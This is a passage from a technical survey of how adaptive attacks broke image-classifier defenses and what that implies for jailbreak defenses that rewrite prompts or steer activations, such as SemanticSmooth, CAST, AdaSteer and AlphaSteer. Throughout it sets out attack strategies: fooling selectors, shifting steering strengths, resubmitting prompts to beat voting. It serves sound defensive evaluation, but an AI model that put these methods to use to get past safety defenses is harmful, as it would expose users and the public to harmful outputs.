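### Adaptive tests by the defenders themselves

By 2020 nearly every defense paper included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to get around all thirteen defenses they tested, which came from leading conferences. The defenders' mistakes were mostly in how they had set up their own attacks.

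Some evaluations stopped their attacks too early. One defense averaged several classifiers trained to disagree with one another, and its paper reported 48.4% robust accuracy against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different type of attack reduced it to 0%.

The k-Winners-Take-All defense resembles a hard selector. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the input determines which parts of the network stay active. Changing an image by a tiny fraction of a percent could change which values survived and make the loss jump. Between jumps the loss was nearly flat, so the gradient did not reflect them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes around each image to estimate the slope across many jumps. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from the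 reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The designers had relied on transfer attacks to check the defense, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time.

A third case involves an actual choice between protections. The defense had a separate detector for each class. A classifier first labeled the image, and the detector for that label then decided whether to accept it. In the designers' own attack, once the classifier was wrong, the search maximized

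$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x'),$$

the highest score that any detector for a wrong class gave the altered image $x'$. But only the detector for the predicted class matters, so the search could spend its effort on a detector that would never see the image. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class $t$, pushed the classifier toward it, and then raised only the score $h_t(x')$. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. An attacker could treat a jailbreak defense in the same way, by picking one component, searching for a prompt that both reaches and defeats it, and then trying the next.

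Another detector accepted an image only if random noise did not change the prediction and a short attack could change it. Ordinary images usually pass both tests. Standard attacks tended to produce adversarial examples that failed one of them, because the images were either too close to the boundary between two labels or too far from it. This made the two tests seem to conflict, and the detector's designers assumed that any attacker would face that conflict. Their own attack combined four objectives into one loss, which was very hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example far from the boundary and moved it gradually back toward the original image until it passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without a single detection.

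If existing attacks fail to find a prompt that both looks harmless to a selector and gets a harmful answer, that is weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's results support this. Its designers ran it on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

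The argument is less convincing for AI agents that can read a paper and write a new attack. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defenses, and the best agent broke 21% of them. A different agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defenses written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

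### Nine defenses that adapt to each image

The defenses that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 are the closest precedent for input-dependent jailbreak defenses. Most resemble a defense that varies its strength more than one that switches between models, because they do not choose from a list of components.

The table names each defense by the lead author of the paper that proposed it. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10. "Plain model" is the same classifier without the adaptive step, and "cost" is the computation needed to classify an image, as a multiple of the plain model's.

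| Defense | What it adapts | Cost | Reported | Re-tested | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, 2020 | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Chen, 2021 | Internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Qian, 2021 | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Yoon, 2021 | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alfarra, 2022 | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Wu, 2021 | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
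| Mao, 2021 | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Hwang, 2021 (AID-purifier) | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Kang, 2021 | Internal representation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

The row for Chen uses a smaller limit on the changes, 2/255. Its "reported" figure is from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, whereas the original paper reported 50%.

The last five defenses were added to classifiers that already resisted attacks fairly well. One made no difference, and the other four made the classifier weaker. For three of those four, the loss was between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points, in tests that mostly used 1,000 images. Differences that small could partly reflect chance, so it is safer to conclude that none of the five helped. But the re-tested accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them further. On the SVHN house numbers, for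 example, a longer search cut AID-purifier's accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%.

Comparing a defense only with an unprotected model can hide this problem. If the unprotected classifier has 0% robust accuracy, any accuracy that remains under attack can be reported as a gain. Yoon's defense did raise robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better and adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

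#### How the original tests failed

The Shi defense cleans each image in several steps. Its main test used attacks made against the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defense with BPDA. The usual shortcut of treating the cleaning as $h(x)=x$ uses only the gradient at the final image, so they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead. This pushed the whole cleaning process toward a wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, the defense's accuracy was 3.7%.

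Yoon's defense was tested with BPDA, but its designers didn't need it. The cleaning process was random but differentiable, so an attacker could compute its true gradient. Croce and colleagues did so, averaging over 200 random draws at each step, and reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7% in only ten steps.

The defense in the Chen row works much like steering in a language model. For each image, it computes corrections and adds them to the classifier's internal activations. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because it is hard to obtain the gradient of the process that computes the corrections. Croce and colleagues let the defense compute its corrections, treated them as constants, and took the gradient of the final classification only. This rough approximation lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger search lowered it to 5.6%. An evaluator could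 try the same shortcut on a defense that computes a steering strength for each prompt.

Alfarra's defense could not have worked. It nudges each image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the label it has already chosen. Apart from rare rounding errors, this never changes the label, so every image that fools the plain classifier also fools the defended one. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which interferes with attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Under an attack that used only the final labels, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

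Several of the other results came from AutoAttack's unaltered images, which made up most of the transfer tests of the Kang, Mao and Wu defenses. The Mao defense kept 67.0% accuracy on images from AutoAttack, but 63.9% on images from one of AutoAttack's component attacks, set to always return its strongest attempt. A direct attack on the whole defense reduced accuracy to 58.4%. A collection of stored jailbreaks could have the same fault if the attack program saved the plain request each time its search failed. The undefended model already refuses most plain requests, so including them would make any defense look good.

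In Croce and colleagues' tests, the most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so passing any single standard test would have been weak evidence that a defense was robust. They do not conclude that adapting to the input is hopeless.

#### Limits of the remedies

BPDA works only if the attacker can find a good differentiable approximation. Tramèr and colleagues warn that it suits functions that are already almost differentiable and should not be used as a general method for any function that lacks a gradient.

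*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared older defenses, such as blurring and JPEG compression, with defenses that clean images using a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. The older methods leave an image nearly unchanged, so $h(x)=x$ approximates them well. Diffusion models noticeably alter even ordinary images, and the simplest version of BPDA, which uses $h(x)=x$ as its stand-in, is much less effective against them.

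This does not make diffusion defenses safe. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes re-tests that found the defenses' robustness had been overestimated, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to handle the randomness. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) proposed a defense that optimizes each image before classifying it. They found that attacks give "severely inflated robustness estimates" when they fail to compute gradients properly through that optimization. The same mistake has continued for years after Athalye and colleagues described it.

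Jailbreak defenses that rewrite prompts are probably closer to the diffusion case. A summary is very different from the original prompt, so treating the rewriting as if it did nothing would give a poor gradient. For the selector, a more promising stand-in is a mixture of the components weighted by its scores, provided the attacker can see those scores.

### From images to text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models make attacks harder to find and defenses harder to judge. Much of what was learned from image classifiers still applies, because many of the failures had little to do with images. Evaluators get misleading results for text too if they attack the plain model instead of the whole defense, stop a search early, or optimize an objective that does not match the attacker's goal. Comparing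 the defended system with the plain model under equally strong attacks is as informative for text as it was for images.

The gradient methods carry over less well because text is discrete. Pixels can be changed by tiny amounts, but GCG and similar attacks have to turn their gradients into swaps of whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues call this step brittle, and they used GCG on only one of the defenses they re-tested. Automated attacks find worse cases than people do for images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still did better for language models as of early 2025. A failed gradient search is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for text than for images. Averaging over a defense's random choices is still useful, because an attacker can average the scores of several runs without computing a gradient.

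Text attacks also have no agreed limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes, so two papers can report success rates for attackers with very different freedom. It is also unclear which attacks should count. For example, a model may produce harmful text when asked to repeat a passage the attacker supplies, but this reveals no meaningful weakness.

Attackers fooled image detectors with changes too small to see, while an attacker writing a prompt can change every word. That freedom should make a selector easier to fool, but a heavily rewritten request may no longer ask for what the attacker wanted. Image attackers don't have this problem, because a small change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat. The broken image defenses are good evidence that one input can satisfy several automatic checks at once, but they provide little evidence about how often a disguised request stays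 useful.

Finally, success is harder to measure for jailbreaks than for image attacks. An image attack succeeds if the predicted label differs from the correct one, which a program can check without error. Judges of harmful answers make mistakes even without an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that a strong attack may mislead an automated judge as well as the defense, and so appear to have failed. A defense can also score almost perfectly if its filter resembles the judge, since both will miss the same harmful answers. This could easily happen if designers train a selector on the verdicts of the judge that later evaluates it.

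Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view that stopping jailbreaks may be simpler than defending image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain kinds of answer and can refuse doubtful prompts. Being able to refuse does help the defender, but the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 could also reject suspicious images, and this did little to protect most of them.

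## Choosing how to rewrite the prompt

Many jailbreaks depend on their exact form, such as a string of odd characters or a fictional setting, so a defense may stop them by rewriting the prompt before the model answers. SemanticSmooth has seven ways to rewrite a prompt and a small network, called the policy, that chooses among them.

### How SemanticSmooth works

Three of the rewritings change individual words by correcting spelling and grammar, putting verbs in the past tense, or replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms. Three others rework the whole prompt by translating it into French, summarizing it, or paraphrasing it. The last one reformats the prompt with headings and lists. The protected model does the rewriting itself, following a separate instruction for each kind.

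A prompt goes through five steps:

1. The policy reads the prompt and gives each of the seven rewritings a probability.
2. The defense draws ten rewritings from this distribution, with repeats allowed, and the model produces a new version of the prompt for each.
3. The model responds to each version separately.
4. A second language model, GPT-3.5, labels each response as an answer or a refusal, and the majority decides.
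5. The defense returns one response, picked at random from those on the winning side.

Ji and colleagues found that the defense took an average of 51 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model. Running the copies in parallel on four processors reduced the time to 3.4 seconds.

The policy is a public sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, plus one trained layer. It was trained on only 50 jailbreaks made with GCG, 50 made with PAIR and 50 harmless instructions. To save computation, Ji and colleagues calculated the reward for each refused attack or correct answer from a single rewriting, without the vote.

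### What the policy learned

The trained policy mostly chose to summarize or reformat jailbreaks, which changes them a lot. For harmless prompts, it more often chose to correct the spelling or change the tense. It also chose the heavier rewrites for some attacks it had not trained on, such as AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to refine hand-written jailbreaks.

This is sensible for familiar prompts, but an attacker can try to get a light rewriting by making a harmful request resemble an ordinary instruction. Ji and colleagues also tested the defense with the same rewriting fixed for every prompt. This is a forced selection, a test in which the evaluator overrides the selector. When they ran PAIR directly against Vicuna with spelling correction alone, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests, compared with 76% without any defense.

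The attacker may not have to change the policy's choice completely, because the vote exaggerates small shifts. Suppose the policy chooses rewriting $k$ with probability $\pi_k(x)$, and the model answers the rewritten prompt with probability $a_k(x)$. The model then answers each copy with probability $p=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,a_k(x)$. If a tie counts as a refusal, the prompt gets through with probability

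$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{10-j}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers 80% of lightly rewritten copies and 20% of heavily rewritten ones. If the policy chooses a light rewriting a third of the time, then $p=0.4$ and the prompt gets through 17% of the time. If it chooses one two thirds of the time, then $p=0.6$ and the prompt gets through 63% of the time.

### The tests on Vicuna

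Ji and colleagues first tested SemanticSmooth in 2024 on 50 harmful requests. The table shows the success rates of transferred and direct attacks on Vicuna. The last column gives the share of 541 harmless instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Rewriting | PAIR, transferred | AutoDAN, transferred | PAIR, direct | AutoDAN, direct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
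| Always correct spelling | 52% | 50% | 68% | 84% | 42.9% |
| Always change tense | 50% | 48% | 62% | 76% | 42.0% |
| Always summarize | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Random choice | 44% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 30.7% |
| Learned policy | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

Vicuna dates from 2023, so the rates are mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons are still useful. The policy worked less well against direct attacks than against transferred ones, cutting PAIR's success rate by a little over half.

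The policy was barely safer than always summarizing. Under direct attack, the gap was two requests out of 50, or four percentage points, for both PAIR and AutoDAN. The version of the paper published in December 2025 has a larger test of 150 requests, in which PAIR succeeded on 54 against the policy and 62 against constant summarizing. PromptRS, which refines a jailbreak by random search, succeeded on 34 against the policy and 40 against constant summarizing. Both attacks succeeded less often against the policy on all three models tested, so it is probably slightly safer against attacks that aren't designed to get around it.

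The policy's main advantage is on harmless prompts. Summarizing every prompt cut the share of instructions followed from 46.8% to 29.1%, while the policy cut it only to 44.2%. The policy had trained on other instructions from the same collection, which may have helped, but it also did well on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions it had not trained on. In the 2025 tests, accuracy there was 74.8% with the policy, 65.6% when every prompt was summarized and 76.4% with no defense. None of these benchmarks focuses on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as requests for crime fiction. The policy might well summarize those too, and lose details the user wanted.

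#### What the direct attacks left out

None of these attacks had an objective aimed at the policy, so they would steer it toward light rewritings only by accident.

Ji and colleagues left GCG out of the direct tests because it needs gradients and the defenses are not differentiable. The attacks on image classifiers showed that this is a weak reason. An attacker doesn't even need a smooth approximation for the policy, because the policy is an ordinary neural network. With its weights, the attacker could calculate how each word of the prompt affects the probabilities.

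One of the direct searches also seems to have been failing. PromptRS prompts transferred from undefended Vicuna succeeded against the policy on 28.7% of requests, but the direct attack succeeded on only 22.7%. The direct figure must therefore understate the attack's potential success rate, as with thermometer encoding for images. The random rewritings may have made the feedback too noisy for the search, and averaging over several runs might have reduced that noise.

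### Tests that leave out the policy

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited six defenses on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts compiled largely from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. With semantic smoothing, the mean attack success rate was 16.00%, 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defense. This seems at first to show that SemanticSmooth is useless.

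However, the audit almost certainly did not test the learned policy. Pratap and colleagues describe the policy network in their background section, but their configuration consists only of seven rewritten copies of the prompt and a vote. They restricted the study to defenses that anyone can add to a standard model without fine-tuning, and they report no policy training. Their result is therefore evidence about the rewritings. They also did not adapt the attacks to any defense.

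The increase, from 80 successes in 600 undefended conversations to 192 in 1,200 defended ones, could easily be due to chance. Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, so the defense had nothing to improve. On the other two, the success rate rose from 24% to 32% (Microsoft's Phi-4) and from 56% to 62.5% (IBM's Granite 4.1). This is weak evidence that rewriting does harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much on the models that needed it.

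Software that implements the defense can also leave out the policy, as *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm* does in panda-guard, an open toolkit for testing jailbreak defenses. By default, the code picks one of six rewritings at random the first time it runs, then applies that same rewriting to every later copy and prompt. A researcher who used this code unchanged could report a result for "semantic smoothing" that measured only spelling correction.

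Pratap and colleagues think rewriting failed because the jailbreaks in their collection work through their meaning, which a faithful rewrite preserves. This can't be the whole explanation, since PAIR prompts also work through their meaning and summarizing stopped most of the transferred ones on Vicuna. How well rewriting works seems to depend on how the request is disguised. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a version that paraphrases each prompt five times, on models that read both images and text. The success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request in a code template, fell from 59% to 2%. But the success rate rose from 1% to 10% for an attack that hides the request in a cipher, and from 34% to 51% for one that uses a distracting grid of images. Across all attacks, 81% of the harmful requests still got through.

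Rewriting can even make an attack easier to read. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, the nonsense suffix disappeared in 17 of them. In the other 83, it became a readable instruction, such as to write the answer as code or in a cheerful tone. Most of these readable versions probably failed as jailbreaks, because paraphrasing every prompt let through only 12% of transferred GCG attacks. Still, a designer can't assume that heavier rewriting is always safer. A policy trained on GCG and PAIR also hasn't been able to learn which disguises need a different kind of rewriting.

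### Choosing at random

Choosing rewritings at random would leave the attacker no policy to manipulate. But on Vicuna, direct PAIR attacks succeeded on 58% of requests with random choice, compared with 34% with the policy, because random choice keeps using the weak rewritings on obvious attacks. If an attacker could make the policy always choose spelling correction without weakening the request, PAIR's success rate might approach 68%. Always summarizing would be safer than random choice or a policy manipulated this way, at 38%.

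In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues first damage each copy of the prompt by inserting, deleting or replacing characters or words at random. They then repair each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewritings, so that the model receives normal text, and take a vote as before. The damage is always random, but one version of the method picks the rewriting at random and the other uses a learned policy.

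The version with the policy did much better. Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against both versions on a smaller Vicuna model, and it succeeded on 40% of requests with random repair and 22% with the policy. When they re-tested SemanticSmooth in the same way, PAIR succeeded on 48% with random choice and 28% with its policy. The random damage therefore seems to help somewhat, but the strongest version again has a selector that reads the prompt, and PAIR again had no objective aimed at that selector.

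The methods also differ in what they return when the vote favors answering. SemanticSmooth returns a response to one of the rewritten prompts, so the attack has to survive that rewriting. Lin and colleagues return the model's response to the original prompt. Harmless users benefit because they get an answer to exactly what they asked, but once an attack passes the vote, damaging and repairing the prompt no longer protects the final answer.

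#### Trying again

An attacker can't control a random draw, but can resubmit the same prompt to get a new one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help only if they differ, and that a defense's random choices can make them differ. This also applies to SemanticSmooth with its policy, because the policy sets only the probabilities for the random choice.

Voting limits how much the attacker gains from resubmitting a prompt. In the formula above, a prompt with $p=0.4$ gets through 17% of the time with one submission and 84% of the time with ten. With $p=0.2$, the chances are only 0.6% and 6%. Repetition is therefore most useful for a prompt that is already close to winning the vote. Some of the additional successes may also be incoherent text that the evaluator accepts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model can give a harmful response after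 refusing the identical request, but leaves this possibility open.

The "guarantee" in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper does not remove the problem. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model refuses a single damaged and repaired copy, and let $N$ be the number of copies. Lin and colleagues prove that the vote refuses the prompt with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}.$$

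With ten copies and $\epsilon=0.05$, the model has to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time, and an attacker will look for prompts that it refuses less often. Lin and colleagues argue that enough random damage will raise $\alpha$ to the required level, assuming it grows by at least $L$ times the share of the prompt damaged. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change, so it doesn't ensure that $\alpha$ rises at all. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only one submission. A prompt that the defense refuses 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 independent submissions.

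## Switching internal adjustments on and off

Rewriting changes the text before the model reads it. A defense can instead leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal values as it reads. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as an activation. Steering adds a vector to that list:

$$h' = h+\lambda r.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. To find an $r$ that makes the model more likely to refuse when added, researchers run the model on many harmful requests. They then take the average activation on the requests it refuses and subtract the average on the ones it answers.

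Steering every prompt this way is about as strict as a component can be. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open models against seven types of jailbreak. The steering stopped every attack on two models and 99.4% of attacks on the third. But it also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1 answered from 92.4% to 4.0%, and Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 96% to 1%. A defense needs a selector if it is to steer only the harmful prompts.

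### A switch with a threshold

The simplest selector is an on-off switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a defense known as CAST, which compares the activation with a second vector $c$, the condition vector:

$$h' = h+f\big(s(h)\big)\,\alpha v,\qquad s(h)=\text{sim}(h,\text{proj}_c h),\qquad f(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

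Here $v$ is the refusal vector, $\alpha$ its strength, $\text{proj}_c h$ the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim the cosine similarity. Written out, the score is $|h\cdot c|/(\lVert h\rVert\lVert c\rVert)$, so it measures how much of the activation lies along $c$. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection.)

To find $c$, they collected activations from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold $\theta$, and whether to steer above or below $\theta$. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and steering below 0.048. The model then refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

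Those were plain requests, and jailbreaks are harder for the switch to detect. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on seven types of jailbreak. CAST raised the share of attacks stopped from 38% to 63% on Llama-3.1, but only from 41% to 42% on Qwen2.5. They explain that the condition vector separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts.

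Sheng and colleagues measured much better protection from CAST, about 81% on Llama-3.1 and 67% on Qwen2.5. But in their version, all three models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1, they traced this to CAST's scores, which mostly fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Both teams were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and their different results suggest that its performance depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. Neither comparison shows how well CAST would do against an attacker who targets the score, and who would only have to move that one number across $\theta$ to turn the steering off completely.

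### Strengths that vary with the prompt

AdaSteer, the defense that Zhao and colleagues proposed, has no threshold. It adds two vectors, one toward refusal and one toward compliance, and computes a strength for each:

$$h' = h+\lambda_r v_R+\lambda_c v_H,\qquad \lambda_r=w_r\,p_R+b_r,\qquad \lambda_c=w_c\,p_H+b_c.$$

The numbers $p_R$ and $p_H$ give the activation's position along two directions, $d_R$ and $d_H$, measured from the average of the harmful prompts that the model answers. $d_R$ points from that average toward harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $d_H$ points toward harmless prompts that it answers. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues recorded how much steering each harmful prompt needed before the model refused it. For the second, they recorded how much steering toward compliance each wrongly refused harmless prompt needed. They then adjusted the lines on a small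 set of jailbreaks that did not overlap with the test prompts.

The two vectors turn out to lie on the same line. Zhao and colleagues set $v_R=d_R$ and $v_H=d_R\,(d_R^{\top}d_H)$, and the product in brackets is a single number, $\kappa$. The defense therefore reduces to

$$h' = h+(\lambda_r+\kappa\lambda_c)\,d_R.$$

At a given layer, the selector outputs only a net strength, which depends linearly on $p_R$ and $p_H$. An attacker with the model's weights can compute this strength exactly and see which changes to the prompt would lower it.

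The published averages for Llama-3.1 suggest that such an attacker might try to raise $p_H$. GCG prompts that had jailbroken the undefended model and harmless prompts from XSTest both received a refusal strength of 0.08, but the compliance strength was 0.01 for the GCG prompts and 0.32 for XSTest. Compliance strength depends only on $p_H$, which averaged −17 for the GCG prompts, +18 for XSTest and +6 for ordinary instructions. If an attacker could raise a GCG prompt's $p_H$ to the level of an ordinary instruction while keeping its request intact, the prompt would get roughly the treatment meant for harmless prompts.

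AdaSteer may leave a model less protected against some harmful prompts than it would be with no defense. It raised the share of borderline harmless prompts that the models answered from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama-3.1 and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma-2, partly by pushing the models away from refusal. A harmful prompt that resembles these harmless ones could get the same push. AdaSteer stopped between 86% and 92% of the jailbreaks in the main tests, compared with 30% to 41% without it, but none of those tests was designed to cause this.

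#### A map that ignores harmless activations

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed steering vector with one that it computes from the activation:

$$h' = h+\lambda\,\tilde\Delta P h.$$

The matrix $P$ is meant to remove whatever harmless prompts have in common. Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and found the directions in which those activations were smallest. They typically kept 60% of all directions, and $P$ projects an activation onto these. For most harmless prompts $Ph$ is close to zero, so the steering is too. They then fitted $\tilde\Delta$ on 2,000 harmful prompts by minimizing

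$$\lVert\tilde\Delta P H_m-R\rVert^2+a\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $H_m$ are the harmful activations, every column of $R$ is the refusal vector, and $a$ controls a penalty against overfitting. The result is a map that should return roughly $r$ for a harmful prompt and almost nothing for a harmless one.

AlphaSteer stopped 92% to 98% of attacks across the seven types of jailbreak, depending on the model, and barely changed scores on mathematics and general instructions. None of the seven types appeared in its training data, so these results are better evidence of generalization than most selectors have.

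Some of this protection is lost when the steering is slightly weaker. Sheng and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer at several steering strengths $\lambda$ against FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping characters or words. Against one version of the attack, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of attempts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5. The strength multiplies $\tilde\Delta Ph$, so a prompt that makes this vector a fifth shorter gets the same steering at 0.5 as the original prompt got at 0.4. An attacker might therefore only need to make the activation look slightly less harmful, rather than harmless.

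#### Rescaling attention heads

AttentionSwitch, introduced earlier, multiplies the outputs of selected attention heads and adds nothing. For a head $j$ at token position $t$, the factor is

$$\alpha_{jt}=\exp\!\left[\lambda\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_{jt}^{\top}w_j}{\sqrt{d}}+b_j\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde q_{jt}$ is the head's normalized query vector (the part of its internal state that determines which earlier tokens it attends to), $d$ is the length of that vector, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned. Obidov and colleagues set $\lambda=\log 5$. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no head can become more than five times stronger or weaker. The defense rescales 20% of the heads, and only while the model reads the prompt. The answer changes because the model keeps referring back to what it stored during that reading.

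Training first fits factors for all the heads, then jointly learns which heads to keep and how to scale them, and finally refines the factors for the chosen heads. It rewards refusals of harmful prompts and the model's usual answers to harmless ones. The factor varies smoothly, but tanh is nearly flat near the factor's upper and lower limits, so the gradient there provides little information about how to change it.

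MoGU, a 2024 defense by Du, Zhao and colleagues, also adjusts on a continuous scale, but it does so by blending two versions of the model, one that tends to help and one that tends to refuse. A learned router sets the weight of each version for each prompt. If the helpful version complies more readily than the original model, an attacker who shifts the weight toward it could get an answer that the original would have refused. AdaSteer's compliance vector carries the same risk.

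### How well the selectors separate prompts

The developers mostly used standard benchmarks to measure harm to ordinary use. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested for it with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. From each request they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the request's structure and five reused its alarming words.

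The table averages the results over the four models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 98% | – |
| Every prompt | 90% | 52% | −16 |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | −1 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7 |

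All three selectors kept far more of the harmless answers than constant steering did, but they also let more harmful prompts through. Nobody had optimized these prompts against the defenses. On Gemma 3, simple rewording and similar changes got 34% of the harmful prompts past AlphaSteer.

The selectors did worst on Llama-3.1, where each made the model refuse more than a quarter of the similar harmless prompts, compared with 3% without a defense. With CAST, its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so a general exam would not have revealed the problem.

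Most of the prompts that AlphaSteer wrongly refused on Llama-3.1 resembled harmful requests in structure rather than wording. Sheng and colleagues had reported almost no loss on XSTest for the same model, but XSTest mainly tests reactions to alarming words, so it is poorly suited to finding this fault. If a selector responds partly to structure, an attacker may be able to weaken its response by restructuring the prompt while keeping the same request.

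### Safe defense or slow search?

Sheng and colleagues ran GCG directly against AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1, with full access to the defense. They compared AlphaSteer with the undefended model and with constant steering.

| System | Attacks stopped after 200 steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Constant steering | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 95.5% | 1.78 |

They attribute AlphaSteer's result to its changing steering vector, which gives GCG "a more complex geometry" and slows convergence. But slower convergence doesn't show that no successful suffixes exist. If GCG only takes longer to find them, an attacker can run it for longer.

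The GCG search ran for few steps. GCG commonly runs for 500, and Croce and colleagues used 1,000 against one image defense. Steps against images and text are not equivalent, but searching over text is harder, which is a reason not to use fewer steps. GCG also failed on more than half the requests when there was no defense. If the loss is averaged over the tokens of the target phrase, as is usual, a loss of 1.28 corresponds to a typical probability of 28% per token, so even the search against the undefended model was far from making that phrase likely.

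The result for constant steering is another reason for doubt. In the main test on Llama-3.1, constant steering stopped every GCG prompt and AlphaSteer stopped 97%, as expected, since constant steering is the stricter defense. Under direct attack, however, constant steering did worse than AlphaSteer by 16 percentage points. AlphaSteer is designed to add roughly the same vector as constant steering to harmful prompts and less to harmless ones, so an attacker can try to reduce its steering by making a prompt look harmless. Nothing in the prompt can reduce a constant vector. The attack therefore had an extra way to succeed against AlphaSteer, and its lower success there may simply mean that the search failed.

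This isn't proof, because the two systems may have used different strengths, and AlphaSteer may add more than the refusal vector when it meets an unusual suffix. One check that takes little compute would be to try the suffixes that beat constant steering on AlphaSteer, then use them as starting points for a longer search. If AlphaSteer still stopped nearly all the suffixes after the loss had leveled off, the case for its robustness would be much stronger. For now, the test shows that AlphaSteer resists a short, generic GCG search. That resistance has some value against attackers with little computing power, but the test doesn't show how many successful prompts exist.

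### AttentionSwitch under direct attack

Obidov and colleagues report that AttentionSwitch rejected 96.58% of attacks in the main test and 85.23% in an adaptive test, where GCG and PAIR ran directly against the defended model. Both figures are averages over five models.

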